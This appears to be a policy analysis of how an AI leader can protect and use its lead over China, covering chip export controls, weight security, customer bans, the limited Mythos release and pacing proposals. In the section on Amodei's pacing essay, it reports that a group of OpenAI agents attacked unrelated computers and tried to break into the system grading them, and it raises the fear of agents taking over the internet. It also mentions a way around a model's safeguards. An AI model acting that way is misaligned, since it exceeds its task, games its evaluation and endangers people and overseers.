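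Gan's result supports strong security only if a leader can halve diffusion. The rival also learns from published papers and products on sale, which laboratory security doesn't restrict. The leader should therefore apply s only to the part of diffusion that its restriction can affect.

### Which actors a restriction delays

A restriction may stop most people from getting a model but barely delay a determined state. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for a laboratory deciding whether to publish a model useful for both attack and defence. Withholding the model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar capability. A government can steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software usually can't.

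Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute for the withheld model at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers need 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders need 1.43, so withholding the model gives attackers an advantage. If a state rival needed seven months on average, the chance that it still lacked a substitute after a year would be only 18%.

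Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping control of the model was best for society in 18.3% of them. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6%, giving selected defenders early access before publication in 31.3%, and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they aren't probabilities. Keeping control was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

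The model measures the benefit to society rather than the length of the lead, so it doesn't show that withholding a model helps the rival catch up. But it does show why a leader shouldn't estimate s from the number of people a restriction keeps out, since a rule that excludes 99% of would-be users may barely reduce what reaches the one rival that matters.

Withholding has had a visible effect in at least one case. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms access to a frontier model. Relative to the excluded Chinese and Russian firms, those with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software. This is better evidence than the assumptions behind a calculation, but it concerns the use of a finished product. It doesn't show how much withholding it slowed AI research in China, or how long the difference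 will last.

Secrecy can also change how fast each side chooses to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a similar problem by assuming that outsiders see a firm's capabilities only after a delay. The break-even rules leave out this effect because they assume that the rival works equally hard whatever it can see.

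### When AI speeds up AI research

Suppose AI triples the leader's research speed, and the rival reaches the same point 12 months later. As with the faster progress since 2024, the calendar gap stays the same, but the capability gap widens, from 12 to 36 months of progress at the old pace. If a leak let the rival reach that point six months after the leader instead, the capability gap would be 18 months of progress at the old pace.

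Each month of the leader's time now produces three times as much progress, but the lead at the new pace is still 12 months, so the theft rule still limits the acceptable slowdown to 15%. Using 36 months in the rule would wrongly raise that limit to 45%, because that figure measures the lead at the old pace. A faster pace increases the harm from a leak and the harm from a slowdown equally, so it doesn't by itself favour stricter secrecy.

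Faster research can still change the decision by making a stolen model more useful for the rival's own research, though compute limits how much the rival can do with it. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed. A rival with the same AI and a ninth of the compute would then work at a third of the leader's speed.

Secrecy may also hinder research less when AI does more of the work, because fewer people need to know the methods. Dean forecasts that at the leading American company, the number of employees with broad access to the newest methods will fall from 2,000 in December 2026 to 300 in April 2027 and 100 by December 2027. If so, a rule that would badly disrupt research today might disrupt it much less a year later.

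Researchers and executives disagree about how much AI already speeds up its own development. Amodei dates the effect to the summer of 2026. He has seen the work from inside, but he also runs a company that sells the AI. Rendall and colleagues think the central role of AI agents in programming may be an early stage of this speedup. In April 2025, Dean forecast that by December 2026 AI would make research twice as fast at the leading American company and 1.5 times as fast at the leading Chinese one.

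The main reason to expect a smaller effect is that experiments need compute as well as ideas. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who imagined each employee replaced by 30 AI copies thinking 30 times as fast. They estimated that this 900-fold increase in thinking would speed up progress only two to 20 times. They expected experiments to queue for compute, though some thought AI could design much better experiments. The interviews date from March 2024, when AI did far less research, so they are more useful for explaining the bottleneck than for judging today's speed.

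Forecasts for the next stage, from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, also vary widely. The middle estimates Gan cites run from nine to 18 months, but the forecasters give a one-in-ten chance that it will take more than 3.6 years, or in one case more than 15.5 years.

AI is probably speeding up research, but a leader shouldn't assume that research is already three times as fast. Epoch AI's capability index was rising by about 14 points a year in the spring of 2026. If the overall pace of progress had tripled, the best models should be improving by about 42 points a year, although outsiders might see this late if companies hold models back. If compute remains the bottleneck, the speed-up will favour the United States, which has far more compute, and leaks of ideas won't remove that part of its advantage.

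### The least certain input

The most important number is s × l, the amount of leaked progress that a restriction would stop. A company can test how much a rule slows its research, but it can't observe most leaks or easily tell which ones the rule prevented.

The available estimates of l vary widely. Espionage saved the Soviet Union roughly a fifth to a third of the time its first atomic bomb would otherwise have taken, which suggests an l of 0.2 to 0.33. Gan's assumptions imply 0.58 to 0.94, but that range includes knowledge that spreads lawfully. If a restriction stopped half the flow, these estimates would justify a slowdown of 10% to 47%. If it stopped a tenth, they would justify only 2% to 9%.

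This uncertainty matters much less for rules that slow research slightly than for rules that slow it a lot. If leaks give the rival 0.2 months of progress a month, a rule that slows research by 2% lengthens the lead if it stops more than a tenth of them. Rules that slow research by 30% and stop nine tenths of the leaks lengthen the lead only if leaks supply more than 0.33 months of progress a month, or about 0.24 if the rules also cut the yearly chance of losing a seven-month lead by 15 percentage points. Before accepting a 30% slowdown, the leader should have evidence that leaks are that large and that the rules would stop nearly all of them.

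## Choosing which assets to restrict

A leader can't guard everything equally, because each restriction takes money or staff time, or slows research. Before choosing, the leader has to know what a restriction would deny the rival, how long the rival would need to find a substitute, what the leader would give up, and how it could tell if the restriction failed. The answers depend largely on whether the rival can copy the asset, as it can with a file but not with a chip.

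### The US chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It also forbade Americans anywhere in the world to support Chinese factories that make certain advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*. It has changed the rules several times since then, mostly to close gaps:

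| Date | What the US government did | What Chinese companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | Buy chips designed to stay just under the limits |
| October 2023 | Limited computing power per unit of chip area and covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Rent chips abroad, smuggle them or buy gaming cards |
| December 2024 | Banned sales of the very fast memory that AI chips need | Use stockpiles, smuggled memory or slower types |
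| January 2025 | Published a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights, but never enforced it | The same as before |
| January 2026 | Approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a high-end chip | Buy it legally, though Beijing told its AI companies to hold off |
| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres abroad that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Rent less than the limit, or smuggle |

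The limit on computing power per unit of chip area was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a few forbidden ones, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

Chip controls hardly slow the leader's own researchers, and the cost falls on companies that sell chips. Nvidia complained that the 2025 rules risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The 2026 rule also hurts some friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for chip designers based in Israel, unless the US government has already approved them. But while chips are scarce, the lost sales cost the United States little. Amazon says it won't have enough computing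 power to meet customer demand this year or next, so other customers will buy the chips that China can't.

### Smuggled and rented chips

China gets most of its AI computing power from American chips. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also publishes on AI risks, reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much. It expects American chips to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. These figures are consistent with each other. If China makes one unit for every 50 that the United States makes, and also gets two of those 50, it has three units to the United States' 48, or one sixteenth as much. The figures may come from the same underlying estimates, so their agreement doesn't prove them right. Without the American chips, the ratio would be 50 to one.

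Some of the chips reach China legally. This year Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are made for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. Other chips are smuggled. One network relabelled top Nvidia AI chips with an invented brand and smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in the largest American data centres.

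Enforcement can reduce the flow of AI chips to China. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries or been replaced by renting chips.

Renting chips is the biggest route around US export controls, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to fly home with the trained model. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026),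 the US Commerce Department had advised that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the customer received no goods, software or technology.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reversed this. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will give a company with a Chinese parent access to more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the requirement can also apply to chips that are already installed, if the data centre starts renting them to such a company. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

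The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running for three months at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would do roughly a tenth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-4 in 2023, which isn't enough to train a frontier model. A Chinese company could rent from several data centres and stay below the limit at each, but the rule adds up data centres that share work. Splitting its rentals this way would therefore be more useful for serving customers than for training one large model.

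It is too early to measure the rule's effect, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule may also be open to legal challenge, since WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had earlier asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The rule also depends on operators being honest about their customers. The US government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

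### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said that export controls leave them short of compute. One said the effect of getting restricted American chips would likely be "huge, really huge". Anthropic wants stricter controls and chose the quotations, but Chinese executives have little reason to exaggerate a weakness to their investors.

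Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that, based on computing power alone, China's models should be about 13 months behind. That is nearly twice the actual gap, so the chip controls seem to limit China's compute without delaying its models by the full 13 months. Anthropic thinks that closing the gaps in the controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. I would treat 24 months as a hope, because it requires both policies to succeed and Chinese companies to find no other way to save compute.

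### Whether chip controls speed up Chinese substitutes

Opponents of chip restrictions argue that a country cut off from foreign chips will learn to make its own. Huawei is their best example. The US government put the company on a trade blacklist in 2019, and four years later Huawei surprised the industry with a phone that ran on a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip, as TechCentral's *Huawei claims chip design breakthrough* recounts. (Fewer nanometres means a more advanced manufacturing process.) Huawei now expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive says his company's share of the Chinese AI chip market has fallen to zero.

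Software makes the move to Chinese chips harder to reverse. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to it. The more software Chinese developers write for Huawei's chips, the less they will want American ones if Washington lifts the controls. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites industry observers who call the move irreversible whatever Washington does.

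The controls have given Huawei customers but have also limited what it can make for them. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader. Huawei aims to produce about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips this year, which Tom's Hardware expects to fall short of demand. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that leading Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run them.

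Huawei can also grow quickly and still fall further behind. An analysis cited by Anthropic expects it to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Nvidia tripled its output from 2026 to 2027, Huawei's would still grow by half. The forecast may be too low. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that Huawei announced in September that its next chip series was three quarters ahead of schedule. But even if Huawei produced twice as much as forecast in 2027, it would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

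A ban on chips creates demand for a substitute, and a ban on chipmaking machines slows its production. The objection that bans encourage a rival to make its own chips is therefore much stronger against a ban on chips alone than against a ban on both. A leader who withheld the chips but sold the machines would create that demand and help the rival meet it.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the previous generation. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. Since 2019, the Dutch and American governments have kept them out of China.

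An algorithmic insight may fit into a few sentences, but much of what ASML and its suppliers know about building EUV machines exists only as the skill of the people who do the work. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss polishes the mirrors to within a fraction of a nanometre. A rival who stole the complete drawings would still have to find people who could make these mirrors and thousands of other parts. Engineers also need years of practice to align the machine and keep it running.

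ASML itself took 18 years to get from a prototype EUV machine in 2001 to the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines in 2019. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese competitors, never brought an EUV machine to market.

China now has a prototype EUV machine too. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished it in Shenzhen early that year. It produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even if China meets the earlier date, it will be at least nine years behind.

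The prototype shows that export controls don't stop people from moving, and that a follower can progress faster than the pioneer did. But the lead has lasted long enough to matter. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to make fine patterns with repeated exposures on older equipment, and each extra step can ruin the chip. If each of 40 extra steps ruined 1% of the chips, about a third of the chips would be lost. TSMC began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and eight years later Huawei's 950PR uses a process of the same class. The American-led group of chipmaking countries is thus several years ahead in manufacturing, while American AI companies are about seven months ahead in models.

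### Model weights

Chip controls can fail gradually, which lets the government tighten them after each failure, but protection of model weights fails all at once because nobody can recall the copies. UK AISI makes the same point about open-weight models, whose developers cannot monitor users or withdraw the model after release.

Restricting weights denies the rival a finished model. The rival can build its own instead, which takes about seven months at the present gap. The burden on the leader is moderate, because most researchers don't need the weights file.

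The leader may never find out that a model was stolen. A government that steals one can run it in a closed data centre and never release it. Even if a rival's product later repeats the leader's odd phrases and mistakes, the cause could be distillation rather than theft. The leader therefore can't wait for evidence of a theft before improving its security.

A company also has to start work on security long before it has the model it most wants to protect. Suppose it expects to train a model in January 2029 that can do most AI research by itself, and needs two and a half years to build a secure data centre, check the staff and test the defences. It would have to start by July 2026. If it starts in January 2027, it can either train the model in a building that a foreign state could probably break into, or wait six months, which is most of a seven-month lead. The protection has to be in place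 when training begins, because companies save copies of the unfinished weights during training.

The US government has left this mostly to the companies. Its January 2025 rules included an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, but the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Holland & Knight. Little changed in practice because nobody had enforced the control, and even if enforced, its licence requirement wouldn't have prevented theft.

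### Algorithmic insights

Insights are the hardest assets to choose among because a large company produces hundreds of them and can't guard them all. It makes more sense to restrict a few that the rival is unlikely to find soon, that customers can't infer from the product, and that only a small number of people need to know.

A training technique that helps only in the largest models and that 15 people understand meets all three conditions, so the company should keep it off shared systems and ask those 15 people not to discuss it elsewhere. A new way of making a model reason is probably worth more, but it fails the first two conditions once the product is on sale. The company can guard it usefully and with little effort until release, but not for a year afterwards. A data-cleaning system that 200 engineers use every day falls in between. The company can protect the code without trying to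 stop the engineers from talking about the general idea.

Some results are worth publishing even if the rival doesn't have them. A better test for whether a model deceives its users helps the rival make its models safer too, and outside researchers may find mistakes in the test. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, so their testing has room to improve. If a safety method also makes models much more capable, as learning from human feedback did, the company has to decide which effect matters more before publishing it.

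Chip controls also make secrets worth keeping for longer, because a rival without enough compute for its experiments takes longer to find the same methods. It is hard to tell when secrecy has failed, but the best sign is a rival's model or paper that contains the leader's arbitrary choices.

### Barring customers by nationality or ownership

Most leading American AI companies don't sell to customers in China. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred sales to any company majority-owned by entities in China or another restricted region, wherever the company is based. Chhabra (2025), who heads national security at Anthropic, told the US Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that no other frontier AI company had done this.

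The bar stops a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary from opening an account openly, but not from opening one by hiding who owns it. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude on a huge scale eight to ten months after the bar. The bar does give Anthropic clear grounds for closing an account once it discovers the owner, and it keeps Claude out of ordinary business use in Chinese-owned firms. It is doubtful that this affects the lead in AI research.

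A government ban in June 2026 was much more disruptive. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter that also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests.

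For more than two weeks, the ban kept American customers and the leader's own foreign researchers from its best models, but it denied China very little. According to Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, several weaker models could find the same software flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. Before restricting a model, a government should check whether the rival's own models can already do what it is worried about. It should also make sure that the company can identify the customers it must exclude.

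### The limited release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic had voluntarily restricted a model two months earlier. In early April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

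On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools eventually, so even the larger programme reached well under 1% of them.

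Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs took longer, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The patch count is early and probably too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Still, it suggests a head start of a few months helps a company with its own security team far more than it helps a volunteer.

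Defenders had little time before another developer had a comparable model. On 30 April, about three weeks after the Mythos announcement, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws. Anyone could already use GPT-5.5, as Willison (2026) pointed out that day. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, while Mythos Preview succeeded in three. With so few attempts, that difference doesn't show which model is better. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before, so Anthropic regained some of its advantage.

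Chinese developers took longer to catch up. In June, security researchers said that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at detecting flaws, according to NDTV's *China's New AI Cybersecurity Tool On Par With Anthropic's Mythos*. It was much worse at turning flaws into attacks. Kimi K3 was still well behind in July, when UK AISI and CAISI reported that it had succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated company attack. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October, and Mythos Preview had appeared about that long before. Mythos therefore had a head start of roughly six months over Chinese open-weight models and three weeks over the nearest American competitor.

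Six months wasn't enough to repair everything. In late October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October". These were disclosures, not attacks, and Lambert's best guess was that more people were finding and patching flaws. But the teams responding to the disclosures were under strain.

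The limited release seems to have been worthwhile for the partners, though Anthropic lost some sales for about two months, until it released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. The case that the restriction slowed China's AI research is much weaker. A leader should use this kind of restriction to give defenders time, and plan for that time to end as soon as any competitor releases an equal model.

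### Choosing two restrictions

The table compares the assets. It lists chipmaking machines separately from chips, because the times differ so much.

| Asset | What a restriction denies the rival | Time to a substitute | Cost to the leader | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Making advanced chips in quantity | Ten years or more for EUV | Lost sales for a few suppliers | A rival's factory produces advanced chips with few defects |
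| Chips, owned or rented | Training, experiments and serving customers | Years at full scale, but months through smuggling or renting | Lost sales, little lost research | Odd trade flows, relabelled chips, large unexplained training runs |
| Weights | A finished model | About the length of the lead | Moderate, if it starts early | Possibly never |
| Insights | Better methods for all future models | Weeks to years | High if the rules cover many people | The leader's arbitrary choices appear in the rival's work |
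| Use of the model | Answers to train on, and the model's help | Three weeks to six months for Mythos Preview | Lost sales and excluded allies | Fraudulent accounts, or an equal model on sale elsewhere |

Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead and can sustain two strong restrictions. Its rival keeps pace by making one month of progress each month, with 0.6 months coming from its own research, 0.3 from leaked insights and 0.1 from distillation. The figures in this example are guesses, but they show how to compare the options.

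For chips, the assumption is that better enforcement keeps out half the American chips the rival would otherwise get. If those chips supply two thirds of the rival's compute, it loses a third of its compute. Under Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, the rival's own research then runs at about 82% of its former speed, and it makes 1.3 months less progress a year. For weights, the assumption is that the yearly chance of theft falls from 20% to 5%, which saves 15% of a 12-month lead, or 1.8 months. For insights, the assumption is that strict rules stop half the leaks and slow research by 10%. For use of the model, the assumption is that holding back new models stops half the distillation and that the lost income slows the leader by 5%.

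| Restriction | Months gained per year | Months lost to slower research | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Chips | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Insights | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Use of the model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The leader should restrict model weights and chips. The two controls work well together because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model, and because a government can enforce chip controls while companies secure their own weights. Lighter measures are enough for insights and use of the model, such as keeping a few methods secret, checking who customers are and giving defenders access a few weeks early.

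The choice of weights is the less certain of the two. If better security cut the yearly chance of theft by only five percentage points, the net gain from protecting weights would fall to about 0.2 months, and the leader should protect insights instead. With a lead of seven months rather than 12, protecting weights would gain 0.7 months, only slightly more than protecting insights. If leaked insights gave the rival 0.6 months of progress each month and its own research only 0.3, strict rules on insights would gain 2.4 months a year, compared with about half a month for chip controls. A leader who finds evidence of leaks on that scale should put insights first.

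## Deciding what the lead is for and expecting the rival's response

A leader that has protected a lead of several months still has to decide how to use it. The leader can build better weapons, repair software before the rival can attack it, bargain while it is strong, or slow down to make its own AI safe. A few months matter little to armed forces, which absorb new technology slowly, but people who defend software can use the time sooner, as they did during the limited release of Claude Mythos. The leader's researchers can keep working while it does any of the first three, but slowing down for safety uses up the months that the restrictions were meant to preserve.

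Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. That plan works only if somebody decides when to stop building the lead and start using it for safety.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing the AI industry down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved as badly could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

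He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on safety research. A slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense to him, because the models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study.

Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, with help from governments where the law stands in the way. Since they can slow down only by as much as they lead, he concludes that democracies should keep that lead "as large as possible", in a passage that Qian quotes. Tighter chip controls, better security and action against distillation would all help.

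The reasoning is sound, but the lead is too short. Amodei wants 12 to 24 months, and the lead is about seven. If American companies gave up 12 months of progress and Chinese companies kept their pace, the Chinese companies would end up five months ahead. The restrictions may not widen the lead in time, either. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei expects them to widen it over three to five years, while the danger he describes is six to 12 months away. For now, most of the extra time would have to come from an agreement with China.

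### What Anthropic committed to

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mainly hand the lead to others, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that it supported a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop "under the same conditions". By the end of November it had slowed down a little on its own.

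The company's first commitment, in September, was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work has begun. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies haven't given evaluators everything they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. Secrecy that protects the lead can therefore make it harder to prove that a company has slowed down.

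The second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to keep the export controls.

Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and pausing the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A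 Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. But Anthropic's researchers kept working and other American companies didn't stop, so the American lead probably shrank by much less than six weeks.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. How far the wait sets a company back depends on how much better each model is at research than the one before. Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. Two weeks with the old model would then set the company back about a day and a half. If the old model doubled research speed and the new one quadrupled it, two weeks would set the company back seven days, and 60 to 90 days would set it back 30 to 45. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI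 was improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei thinks they need to slow down.

### How large a lead is enough

President Trump refused to slow AI development, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the fears about AI a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. If he is right that the winner takes everything, giving up even a month is dangerous, especially as nobody can measure the lead exactly.

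David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that a company frightened by its own models can slow down without anyone's permission. Anthropic's delay shows that this is possible, but Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November shows how little one company can achieve alone. Sacks also suspects that Amodei wants rules that would hold back newer competitors. That is a fair reason to scrutinize any proposed law, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

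On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary accord with six technology executives. It has four layers of checks, from internal controls to an independent board committee (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Companies can carry out all four without slowing down.

The people in Washington who couldn't tell Qian how far ahead was enough still wanted the United States to extend its lead, so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. Qian thinks this demand has no natural end because it comes more from fear of China than from measurements. For example, people point to China's talent, electricity or data, though none of these would matter much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use it for AI. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American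 institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025.

A leader can avoid an endless demand for more by fixing a target in advance:

lead needed = months given up for safety + possible error in the estimate + months that must remain

A government that wants three months for safety testing, allows two months for error and insists on still being four months ahead afterwards needs a nine-month lead. The present lead of seven months would be two months too short. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and a government that agreed with him could start testing sooner.

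Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether a few months will decide anything. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he criticises a May 2026 paper in which Anthropic treats the next two years as decisive. Ding notes that Amodei had earlier expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. Ding says he has himself heard since 2017 that such AI is two years away. He has also studied how earlier technologies spread, including electricity, which took decades to transform armed forces and did so mostly through communication, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to change national power, a short lead is worth less, and the risk that chip controls push China to build its own industry matters more.

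Ding's doubts about the speed of AI progress look weaker than they did in May. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. His evidence about armies and economies still holds, but it applies much less to hacking, because an attacker can use a new model the day it arrives, without reorganising an army. A lead of months can therefore be decisive for software defence while barely affecting the military balance.

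### A nine-month lead and three months of testing

Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and stops improving its models for three months to test them. The table gives the lead in months of progress at the leader's old pace. Measured in calendar time, the lead may still look like nine months when the tests end, because the leader made no progress during them.

| What the rival does during the test | Lead afterwards |
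|---|---|
| Pauses as well | 9 |
| Promises to pause but secretly works at half speed | 7.5 |
| Slows slightly as it has less left to learn from the leader | 6.2 |
| Keeps its old pace | 6 |
| Works 50% faster | 4.5 |
| Keeps its old pace, but had hidden two months of progress | 4 |
| Steals the leader's newest model | 0 |

(The figure of 6.2 comes from Gan's model, assuming that the rival would need 12 months to catch a leader who stopped completely.)

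A leader that wants to stay four months ahead can run the test and keep that lead unless the model is stolen. With a target of seven months, it would also fall short if the rival worked faster or had hidden some progress. The leader should therefore secure the model's weights before it starts a long test. If the yearly risk of theft is 20%, the chance of losing the model during a three-month test is about 5%.

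The test uses up less of the lead if only some of the work stops. If half the research continues and the rival keeps its old pace, the leader loses one and a half months instead of three. But the leader may lose far more if the testers find a serious problem. A repair that took another six months would use up the rest of the lead, so the leader should decide beforehand whether it would accept that.

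Restrictions can recover some of the time. Based on the guesses used earlier to compare assets, protecting weights and chips would add a little over two months a year to a nine-month lead, enough for one such test about every year and a half. A company that tested every new model this thoroughly would use up its lead unless the rival slowed down too.

### How the rival can respond

The break-even calculations left out the rival's reaction. In the example where a restriction lengthened the lead by 0.6 months a year, the gain would disappear if the rival recovered a third of the blocked knowledge by spying harder, or if it sped up its own research from 0.7 to 0.75 months of progress per month. Under Gan's assumption about compute and research speed, the rival would need about 15% more research compute to speed up that much.

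A leader should count against a restriction only the extra effort it causes the rival to make. Chinese companies would invest heavily in AI and domestic chips whatever Washington did, and China already had reasons to spy. But a restriction with a small expected gain can easily fail once the rival responds.

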